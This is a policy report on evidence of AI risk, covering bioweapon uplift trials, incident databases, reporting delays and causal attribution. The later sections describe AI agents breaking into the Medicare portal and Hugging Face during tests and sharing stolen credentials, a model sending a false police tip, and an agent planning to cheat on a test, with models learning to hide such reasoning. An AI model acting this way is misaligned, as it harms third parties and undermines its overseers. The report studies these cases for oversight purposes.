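Researchers can share more without publishing everything. Before a trial starts, they can insist on a contractual right to publish, though those who depend on a developer for access may not be able to get it. For the Active Site trial, an advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The researchers in Paskov's study also suggest tiered access, in which the public gets a summary and trusted readers get the full methods. Regulators should be among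 those trusted readers, and should also ask which trials a developer started but never reported.

### Does a trial make AI look too strong or too weak?

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. There are reasons to suspect either.

Some features of the Active Site trial probably made AI look less useful than it would be to a determined user. Participants were not allowed to study the subject outside their sessions. They used general-purpose chatbots, whereas people outside the trial can spend months building better tools on top of a model. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised for biology that makes fewer errors when analysing genetic sequences, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Researchers also have to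 pick one route to a weapon for a trial, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

Other features of the trial may have made AI look more useful than it is. The control arm could read online forums but could not post on them or email anyone. A real novice could ask a biologist, so some of the chatbot's measured benefit may come from advice that a person would otherwise have given. The models also ran with their safety classifiers off, so they may have helped more than the public versions would.

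An attacker would also have to arrange everything that the researchers supplied, including the laboratory, ready-made pieces of DNA and sequencing results within a day. The trial's success rates therefore don't indicate an attacker's chance of success. It is less clear whether the trial overstates or understates uplift. It missed some of AI's value if AI is good at helping people find equipment and suppliers, but if AI doesn't help with that, many attackers would fail before they could benefit from better laboratory advice.

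Most forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that people who could do the trial's tasks would be much more likely to succeed at building an influenza virus over several months. That supports taking the trial seriously, but no one has tested their judgement.

### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics think these trials are wrong to study novices rather than people with scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A trained person may lack only one technique, which AI could supply, while a novice lacks almost all of them. Trained people also know what to ask and are better at spotting a wrong answer. A model could therefore become dangerous in their hands well before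 novices start to succeed in trials, in which case a regulator who waited for that result would act too late.

One reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 250 million untrained adults and 250,000 trained biologists, and that one person in a million would attempt an attack. The expected number of attackers is then 250 novices and 0.25 experts, so experts account for most of the expected successes only if each is more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice. This may be true while a novice's chance of success is close to zero. But because there are so many novices, AI could do a lot of damage by raising that chance even to a low level.

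Novice trials also establish a baseline. Before the Active Site trial, specialists disagreed widely about what a beginner could do with the internet alone. Righetti argues that having a measured rate will help officials interpret a later trial that finds, say, a gain of 15 percentage points.

The critics are right that a null result with novices cannot clear a model for everyone. Testing experts too would be better, but it is harder because they are expensive to recruit and differ enormously from one another. When the task is to invent something new, researchers also have trouble defining success, and the work needs stricter oversight. To deal with the differences between experts, researchers could have each one do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. Half would use AI on the first task and half on the second, because what people learn from the first may help them with the second.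 Anthropic's planning trial with biologists showed that experts can be tested on planning tasks, but a laboratory version would need two tasks that are safe to perform and equally difficult. Righetti thinks researchers should start piloting such designs now.

### What a trial can decide in time

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti considers the money a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can run such a study, since developers of biology benchmarks have spent similar sums. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Time is the bigger problem, because companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A regulator therefore cannot require every model to pass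 a trial of this kind unless it is prepared to delay releases for months.

Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months, alongside the cheaper benchmark tests that developers can run on each model. Most of the cost is fixed, so one trial could cover several models, and AI companies could fund it jointly. The trials would show how benchmark scores relate to the help novices get in the laboratory. If models with a certain score give little help, a similar score for the next model is somewhat reassuring. A single trial provides only one such comparison, though, so it would take several to show how uplift changes as scores rise.

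He also suggests that, if a regulator needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new people as new models came out. This would shorten the wait for results. But the researchers would also have to keep recruiting for the control arm, because people who join in 2028 may differ from those who joined in 2026 in their experience with AI and their ability to manage without it.

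A positive result also applies to later models more reliably than a null result. If novices using a 2025 model had succeeded far more often than the control arm, a regulator could reasonably have assumed that later models would help at least as much, unless their safeguards prevented it. The finding of no significant difference may not hold for a newer model, because it may give correct advice where the old one failed, as Rodriguez and colleagues found with DNA assembly. An old trial can therefore justify keeping a safeguard more easily than removing one.

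Officials can make trials more useful by deciding beforehand what they would do with each result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for judging when an uplift study shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) If such criteria were set in advance, a result that met them could lead directly to stricter safeguards, and neither the developer nor the regulator could change the threshold after seeing the result.

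Releasing a model before its trial has finished works best when the model runs on its developer's own computers. If the trial shows four months after release that the model gives dangerous help, the developer can still tighten the filters or restrict access, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take back the copies, so the trial has to finish before release, even if that means a delay.

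## What does a count of AI incidents measure?

Booth (2026) wrote in *Time* that reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for all of 2024. AI may be becoming more dangerous, but these figures don't prove it, because a count of incidents doesn't account for how much AI is being used and also depends on who is looking for incidents.

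### How the trackers collect their reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020 and depends on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors review it and group it with other reports of the same event. An entry needs only an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI, so inclusion does not establish that the AI was at fault. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports while most had submitted one. The most active submitters were current or former editors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by mid-2026.

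The database has so few contributors that the count can change when they have more or less time. Fewer reports entered it in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to a limitation in data collection rather than a drop in incidents. The growth Booth describes starts from that year, so it is probably exaggerated.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and the monitor uses the most common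 label. Another model checks whether a new event matches an existing entry. The system follows each story for four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may add a second incident.

The OECD's categories are very broad. In November 2026 its incidents included a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs, and Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which he recovered. Its hazards included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. The total mixes cyberattacks and injuries with events like these, so an official who wants to know about either has to look at the individual entries.

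MIT's tracker uses language models to classify AIID entries by severity, type of risk and cause, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same incidents twice. The classifications are also less reliable than they look in a chart. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model matched or exceeded human agreement on all five classification schemes, but only after the researchers had refined its instructions using the same ten incidents.

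Another public collection, AIAAIC, also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared its size with the AIID's in May 2024. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the two collections with the OECD's monitor and removed duplicates and OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to any actual harm.

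| Collection | Date | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | May 2024 | 657 incidents |
| AIID | March 2025 | 962 incidents |
| AIID | mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents |
| AIAAIC | May 2024 | 905 incidents and controversies |
| OECD | mid-2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| OECD | November 2026 | about 18,935 incidents and hazards |
| All three, combined | September 2026 | 9,001 incidents |

The AIID added just over sixty incidents in June and July 2025, or about 30 a month. The OECD was adding about 330 a month that year, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's description of its method gives two rates, about 10 and about 30 a day, or roughly 300 and 900 a month. The growth between mid-2026 and November fits the higher rate better. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match, so anyone comparing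 years has to check that the same method produced both figures.

### Why a count can rise

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as an identity:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm is recorded

Suppose that people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, that 20 in every million cause harm, and that a database picks up 5% of the harms. There are 200 harms, of which the database records 10. The next year it records 20. Any of the following could explain the increase:

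| | Conversations | Harms per million | Share recorded | Actual harms | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| More use | 20 million | 20 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| More dangerous chatbot | 10 million | 40 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Safer chatbot, much more use | 40 million | 10 | 5% | 400 | 20 |

Each explanation for the count calls for a different response. If the chatbot has become more dangerous, a regulator has reason to investigate the developer. If only reporting has improved, nothing has got worse, and the count gives no reason for a new restriction. If the chatbot is safer but far more people use it, the existing safeguards may be working and still be inadequate for the number of users. The count is 20 in every case, so a regulator needs outside information on two of the three factors (danger,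 usage and reporting) to work out the third.

The factors also affect one another. As AI spreads, it attracts more attention, and journalists report a larger share of incidents. But as AI becomes routine, errors such as a chatbot's are no longer news, and a larger share goes unreported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes both effects in the AIID and suggests that the growth in underreporting is probably much stronger. If so, a rising count understates the rise in harm.

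The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is a poor guide to the rate of harm because the number of news stories is a poor measure of exposure. A wave of articles about stock prices and product launches would lower the share without making anyone safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can mislead in a similar way. If total reports double while one theme's share drops from 20% to 15%, the number of reports on that theme grows by half.

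### Which harms never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. The first is detection. If a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain postcodes, each applicant sees only their own refusal, and nobody may ever notice the pattern. Slow harms spread over many people tend to go undetected.

Someone also has to attribute the harm to AI before it is counted as an AI incident. In 2025 the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, and only about 4,400 mentioned AI. But about 85% of all the complaints concerned a kind of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Mengesha and colleagues therefore think AI played a part in many more cases than the victims realised.

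A harm is recorded only if someone documents it and the record survives. Nobody systematically counts the facial-recognition searches made by state and local police in the US, so there may be no public record of the software's role in a wrongful arrest unless the case reaches a court or a newspaper. The American Civil Liberties Union had found ten such arrests by the end of 2024.

People who have a record of an incident may not share it. Governments sometimes suppress terrorism cases for security reasons. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud in the US complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, which handles consumer complaints. Companies also disclose very little about particular incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator,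 and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Those filings exist to inform investors, so a company can leave out an incident that hurt other people but posed little financial risk to itself.

Even a published report is counted only if the database captures it, which depends heavily on who or what is searching. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AIID. The OECD's broad definitions probably explain part of the gap, but a regulator who relied on the AIID alone would see a much smaller problem.

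The last filter, which Mengesha and colleagues add, is whether the report fits the database's definition of an incident. The AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that this tends to exclude harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking.

Losses compound across the six filters. If a type of harm has a 90% chance of passing each one, the database will contain about half of all cases, but if the chance is 50%, it will contain only one in 64. A fatal crash of a self-driving car in California is much closer to the first type, and a biased credit score in a country with little English-language press is closer to the second. A ranking of risks by number of entries therefore partly reflects how visible they are.

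Comparing the same harm in two years is safer, because a bias that stays constant cancels out. If a database catches 3% of harms in both years, its count doubles when the harms double. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument, but the bias may not stay constant. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared trends inferred from the AIID with the reports that self-driving car companies must file in California. The two agreed barely more than they would by chance, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the same data did find shifts that the statistics had missed, so the entries contain useful information. Still, such weak agreement is discouraging for a kind of incident that journalists cover closely.

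### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors in one case, conversations in which people in the US turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and how that number changed between 2024 and 2025.

The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the OECD's database had eight and 77. Many of the OECD's entries were duplicates or general articles about the problem, and after the researchers removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the conversations they wanted to count end without an injury that a journalist could report, so they had to estimate the number another way.

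They used ChatGPT's weekly user count, the US share of those users and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots to estimate that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had said that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all chatbots over the whole period to estimate exposure, meaning the number of users who had such conversations each week. They then used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate that the response was undesirable 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

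| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

So the risk per conversation fell by 44% while the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. (The paper prints the last calculation as 3/1.7 = 0.55, with the division inverted. It should be (4 ÷ 12) ÷ (2.4 ÷ 4) = 0.56.) An official planning crisis services needs the total number of harmful conversations, while one judging whether chatbots' safeguards have improved needs the share of conversations that are harmful.

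The estimated share of harmful conversations depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying all relevant conversations by the percentage of undesirable responses, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones mostly gives that percentage back. The user numbers only determine how much weight each month gets. In effect, the finding that chatbots became safer is OpenAI's finding about its own models, extended to the whole industry.

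That extension may be wrong. Character.AI and similar services have chatbots that tend to agree with users rather than challenge them, and they are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. OpenAI ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. The estimate starts in January 2024, but OpenAI published no results for models before GPT-4o. Models also tend to behave worse in long conversations. The researchers assumed that the 0.15% had not changed in two years. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure more than tripled.

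Annual totals also hide a reversal. On the paper's assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). The number climbed to roughly 150,000 by July 2025, then dropped to about 29,000 in December, as the estimated share of bad responses fell to 8%. The yearly figures show a growing problem, but the weekly number ended 2025 slightly below its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

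They gave only a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, a 10% probability that both were rising, and a 32% probability that the data were too uncertain to tell. These percentages come from rough guesses about the size of the errors.

The same method gives a much firmer result for self-driving cars, where US companies must report crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles. The estimated probability that the rate was falling as use grew was 91%. The researchers could not tell whether the rate of deepfake investment scams was rising or falling, because nobody knows how many attempts scammers make.

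### Estimating what is missing

Epidemiologists often estimate how many cases have gone unrecorded from the overlap between two incomplete lists. This method is known as capture-recapture, and its simplest form is

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

Suppose one database has 200 incidents of some kind, another has 150, and 60 are in both. The second database includes 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of 500. The two databases together contain 290 different incidents, so 210 would be missing from both.

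Estimates of this kind, and direct comparisons of records, have revealed large gaps even in official statistics. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites research that found that about two thirds of road-crash injuries in the Australian state of Queensland had no matching police record, and that the true number in France was 3.4 times the police count. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that existing records include 62% to 81% of migrant deaths on this route but only 53% to 72% of the fatal incidents, which suggests that small incidents are easier to miss.

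The simple formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every case is equally likely to appear. AI incident databases probably violate both assumptions. The AIID and the OECD draw on many of the same news stories, so an incident on one list is more likely to be on the other. In the example, if shared sources raised the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimated total would fall from 500 to 250, and a regulator would conclude that the databases had found nearly everything. Dramatic incidents also lower the estimate, since they tend to appear on both lists while obscure ones appear on neither. An incident that no newspaper would cover has no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate leaves it out.

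Errors can also go the other way. If a researcher fails to recognise that two entries describe the same event, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high. This is a real risk with the OECD's data because the OECD tends to split long-running stories into separate entries. The migration study used a more complex model that allows for different kinds of incidents, but it warns that some dependence between its lists may remain.

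A better estimate would need a list from a different kind of source, such as hospital records or consumer complaints, or a direct check for missed cases. *Counting the Uncounted* takes the second approach, checking police crash reports that its software had not flagged. A chatbot company could have people review a random sample of the conversations that its filters let through. If they found two harmful ones in a sample of 1,000, a million such conversations would contain about 2,000, but an estimate based on only two cases would be very imprecise. A regulator would need access to the company's data, or at least an independent auditor, to rely on the result.

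### What the databases are good for

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a harm is possible. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. This case shows that a person should check the image before the police arrive, even if the detectors' error rate is unknown. How often such mistakes happen matters more for a proposal to ban the detectors, because a ban would also remove whatever protection they provide.

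Databases can also reveal harms that nobody had thought to look for. Li and colleagues read 499 incidents involving generative AI and added a type of harm missing from the earlier research they had reviewed. Most of the incidents hurt someone other than the person using the system. Jiao and colleagues describe a typical case from Almendralejo in Spain, where students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so a law that protected only its users would not have covered them.

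The number of recorded cases, excluding duplicates and unfounded allegations, is a lower bound on the true number, which can be enough for a decision. Suppose ten wrongful arrests are on record. A legislature that considers ten sufficient reason to restrict facial recognition doesn't have to wait for a better estimate, since any unreported arrests would only strengthen that reason. But if it would act only on evidence of a thousand, the ten recorded arrests don't show whether the true number is that high.

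## How late do incident reports come, and how is AI shown to be the cause?

Several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 took months to become public. Most involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. In most of these incidents, an agent broke into another organisation's computers while its developer was testing it. Reporting delays make the latest months look safer than they were. Once a report arrives, an official still has to work out whether the AI caused the harm, which is easy in some cases and may be impossible in others.

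### From the event to the public

Somebody has to discover an incident, trace it to a particular AI system, tell an authority and tell the public. Each step can add delay, and the steps don't always come in that order. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

The table shows how long developers took to tell anyone outside the company. Where only the month of the event is given, the delay is a range.

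| Case | Event | Developer's disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days |
| Anthropic: breaches during tests | from April | 30 July, to the public | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google: agent incident | May | about 19 September | 3½ to 4½ months |
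| Anthropic: false tip to police | July | 7 October, to the police | 2 to 3 months |

The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. An OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

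Up to 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and at least 29 passed between its discovery and the email. OpenAI attributed the second gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A legal deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only that second gap. Reporting within 15 days of 12 August would have cut the total delay to at most 70 days, and reporting within 48 hours would have cut it to at most 57. To shorten the first 55 days, a regulator would have to require better monitoring or more frequent reviews of old logs.

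The Australian government then added to the delay. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the impact low and informed the country's signals intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. An official at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. A company may therefore send a report well before anyone able to act on it reads it.

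The false police tip shows why late discovery should be distinguished from late disclosure. During an automated test in July, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, where the spam filter caught it. *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reported that Anthropic had hidden this for more than two months. But *Profitable Panic*, a blog post from AI Central, says the company discovered the tip on 28 September, nine days before it told the police. If the blog is right, the main failure was that Anthropic didn't notice what its model had done, and a penalty for concealment would do little about that.

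Even the date of discovery can be unclear. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion says the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. However, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual agent behaviour in a cybersecurity test on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A second alert followed on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. They made some repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI learned of the problem either two weeks before the intrusion began or six days after it ended, depending on which alert counts as discovery.

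OpenAI traced the attack to itself partly by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone. This supports letting victims as well as developers report incidents, since a victim may notice an attack first without knowing who is responsible.

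### Why the latest months look too safe

A count of incidents by the month in which they happened tends to fall towards the present even if nothing has improved, because incidents from last month have had only a few weeks to come to light, while those from last winter have had most of a year.

Epidemiologists face the same problem during an outbreak, and the simplest correction is

estimated incidents = reports received so far ÷ share of reports that normally arrive by this time

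The share of reports that arrive by a given time comes from older months for which nearly all the reports are in. In an invented example, an official looks at the data on 30 September. In the past, 40% of reports have arrived by the end of the month of the incident, 70% by the end of the first month after it, 90% by the end of the second, and 100% by the end of the third.

| Month of incident | Reports received by 30 September | Share normally received by then | Estimated incidents |
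|---|---|---|---|
| June | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| July | 54 | 90% | 60 |
| August | 49 | 70% | 70 |
| September | 32 | 40% | 80 |

After the correction for late reports, incidents rise by 60% between June and September. The raw numbers fall by 36%, and an official who saw only those might credit a safeguard that companies introduced in July. The September estimate is the least certain. It would be 107 if 30% of reports had arrived instead of 40%, and 64 if 50% had. An official could reasonably wait another month or two before drawing a conclusion about September.

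The correction accounts for late reports but not for incidents that nobody ever reports. It also assumes that delays stay the same, but a new law may be intended to shorten them. Suppose a shorter deadline raises the share of reports that arrive within the month from 40% to 80%. Fifty incidents would then produce 40 reports within the month. An official who still divided by 40% would estimate 100 incidents, and the law would appear to have doubled the number of incidents when it had only sped up reporting.

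Recent incidents can also make reporting delays look shorter than they are, because the ones with slow reports are not yet known. An incident on 1 October 2026 with an 84-day delay would not be reported until 24 December, so an estimate made in late November would miss it and include only the October incidents reported sooner. Estimates of the typical delay should use only incidents old enough for slow reports to have arrived.

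Serious cases may also take longer to appear than mild ones. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, together with six cases, which did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware points out that cases affecting a third party go on OpenAI's "Slow Track", while the six came through faster tracks. If other companies do the same, the first reports for any month will undercount incidents that affect third parties. An official would need to estimate the delay for those incidents separately.

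### Who must report, and how soon

Laws in the EU, California and New York require some incident reports. The table lists the main duties, with the EU deadlines as set in the 2024 AI Act.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
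| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours |

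The EU's two reporting duties could leave officials with an incomplete picture. As Mengesha and colleagues note, the reports go to different parts of the EU system, and no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so a lack of reports about high-risk systems before those dates would mean little.

California's law covers only a few kinds of event. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls. Critics have faulted the law for not covering the 2026 intrusions. Nobody died or was injured when agents broke into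 the Medicare portal or Hugging Face, so the loss-of-control category does not apply. A lawyer might argue that some of the agents deceived their developer, depending on the details of each case.

There is also some doubt about when California's 15 days start. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to define "discover" for themselves, because the law does not. After a series of alerts like OpenAI's three, a company could count from the first alert, from when an engineer understood it, or from when an investigation confirmed it. A regulator could reduce this ambiguity by counting from when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

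In September 2026, amid alarm over the intrusions, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The resulting report, published in November, proposes requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. For cases like the Medicare breach, the wider scope matters more than the shorter deadline, because the deadline applies only to incidents that the law covers.

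Federal agencies have written a definition that would probably cover such cases, although companies follow it voluntarily. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that nobody has to be hurt and that unauthorised messages to outsiders can count, so the false police tip might qualify. The agencies also define near misses as events that posed a foreseeable risk of becoming control incidents. The White House may have been blunter. TRT Haber reports that a new federal task force told companies on 10 October to report out-of-control agents immediately or face the consequences.

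Reports to the government may still not reach the researchers who compile incident data. The public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Lawmakers and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the Office of Emergency Services will produce its own report on them from 2027. Researchers estimating the trend in incidents would have to rely on that report and on what companies choose to disclose.

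Heavy penalties can also discourage the reports that a regulator most wants. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and pharmaceuticals. They found that few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because people report less freely when they expect a fine. An AI regulator could address this by running two systems, one that penalises companies for hiding serious incidents and another that lets engineers report near misses in confidence. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

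### Would it have happened without the AI?

A report that mentions AI may include very little about what the AI contributed. "At this moment, we don't have any notion of causality," Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, said of incident monitoring in Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026). A good first test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, but an event usually has several causes without which it would not have happened.

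The Hugging Face intrusion would not have happened without OpenAI's agents. It also might not have happened if OpenAI had kept its usual safeguards on during the test, if users had not left their credentials exposed online, or if Hugging Face's software had been free of vulnerabilities. Which of these to call the main cause depends partly on the decision at hand. An official writing rules for tests will care most about the missing safeguards. An official deciding whether to allow a model's release will want to know whether the public version would behave the same way. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

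Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to blaming the agents at all. Quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argued that people who call AI "rogue" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing the task it was given. She is right that OpenAI had told its models to solve hacking exercises, but it had not told them to attack Hugging Face, and the federal definition depends on that difference. If an outsider had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find, the agencies would treat its actions as instructed and would not regard the agent as the primary cause. A regulator would then look more at how well the developer protects its agents from such instructions and less at how it trains them.

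The cause of an incident is harder to establish when many agents are involved. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes each incident. It gives the example of German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to one another until prices rose, without anyone arranging it. At OpenAI, agents running on two different models left messages for one another and shared the credentials they found. An investigator who examined each agent separately could miss the effect of the messages.

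### Which records settle the question?

When an AI agent breaks into a system, good records can often show what happened step by step. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers keep three kinds. Activity logs contain the agent's instructions, its actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). System documentation describes how the developer trained and set up the model. Information about the agent's tools shows what the agent could do and whether a tool had failed.

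With these records, an investigator can look for causes in the system, in its circumstances and in the agent's handling of the task. Suppose an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger. The logs might show that a web page contained a hidden instruction to do so, and the documentation might show that the developer had not filtered out such instructions. Or the logs might show that the agent had misunderstood the customer. The harm is the same in both cases, but filtering web pages would prevent only the first.

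Investigators should read chains of thought with some caution. Ezell and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat on a test, but they cite evidence that models punished for such reasoning can learn to hide it. A log of actions is more reliable evidence of what an agent did, and the victim's records can provide an independent check. Services Australia, for example, searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email did not mention.

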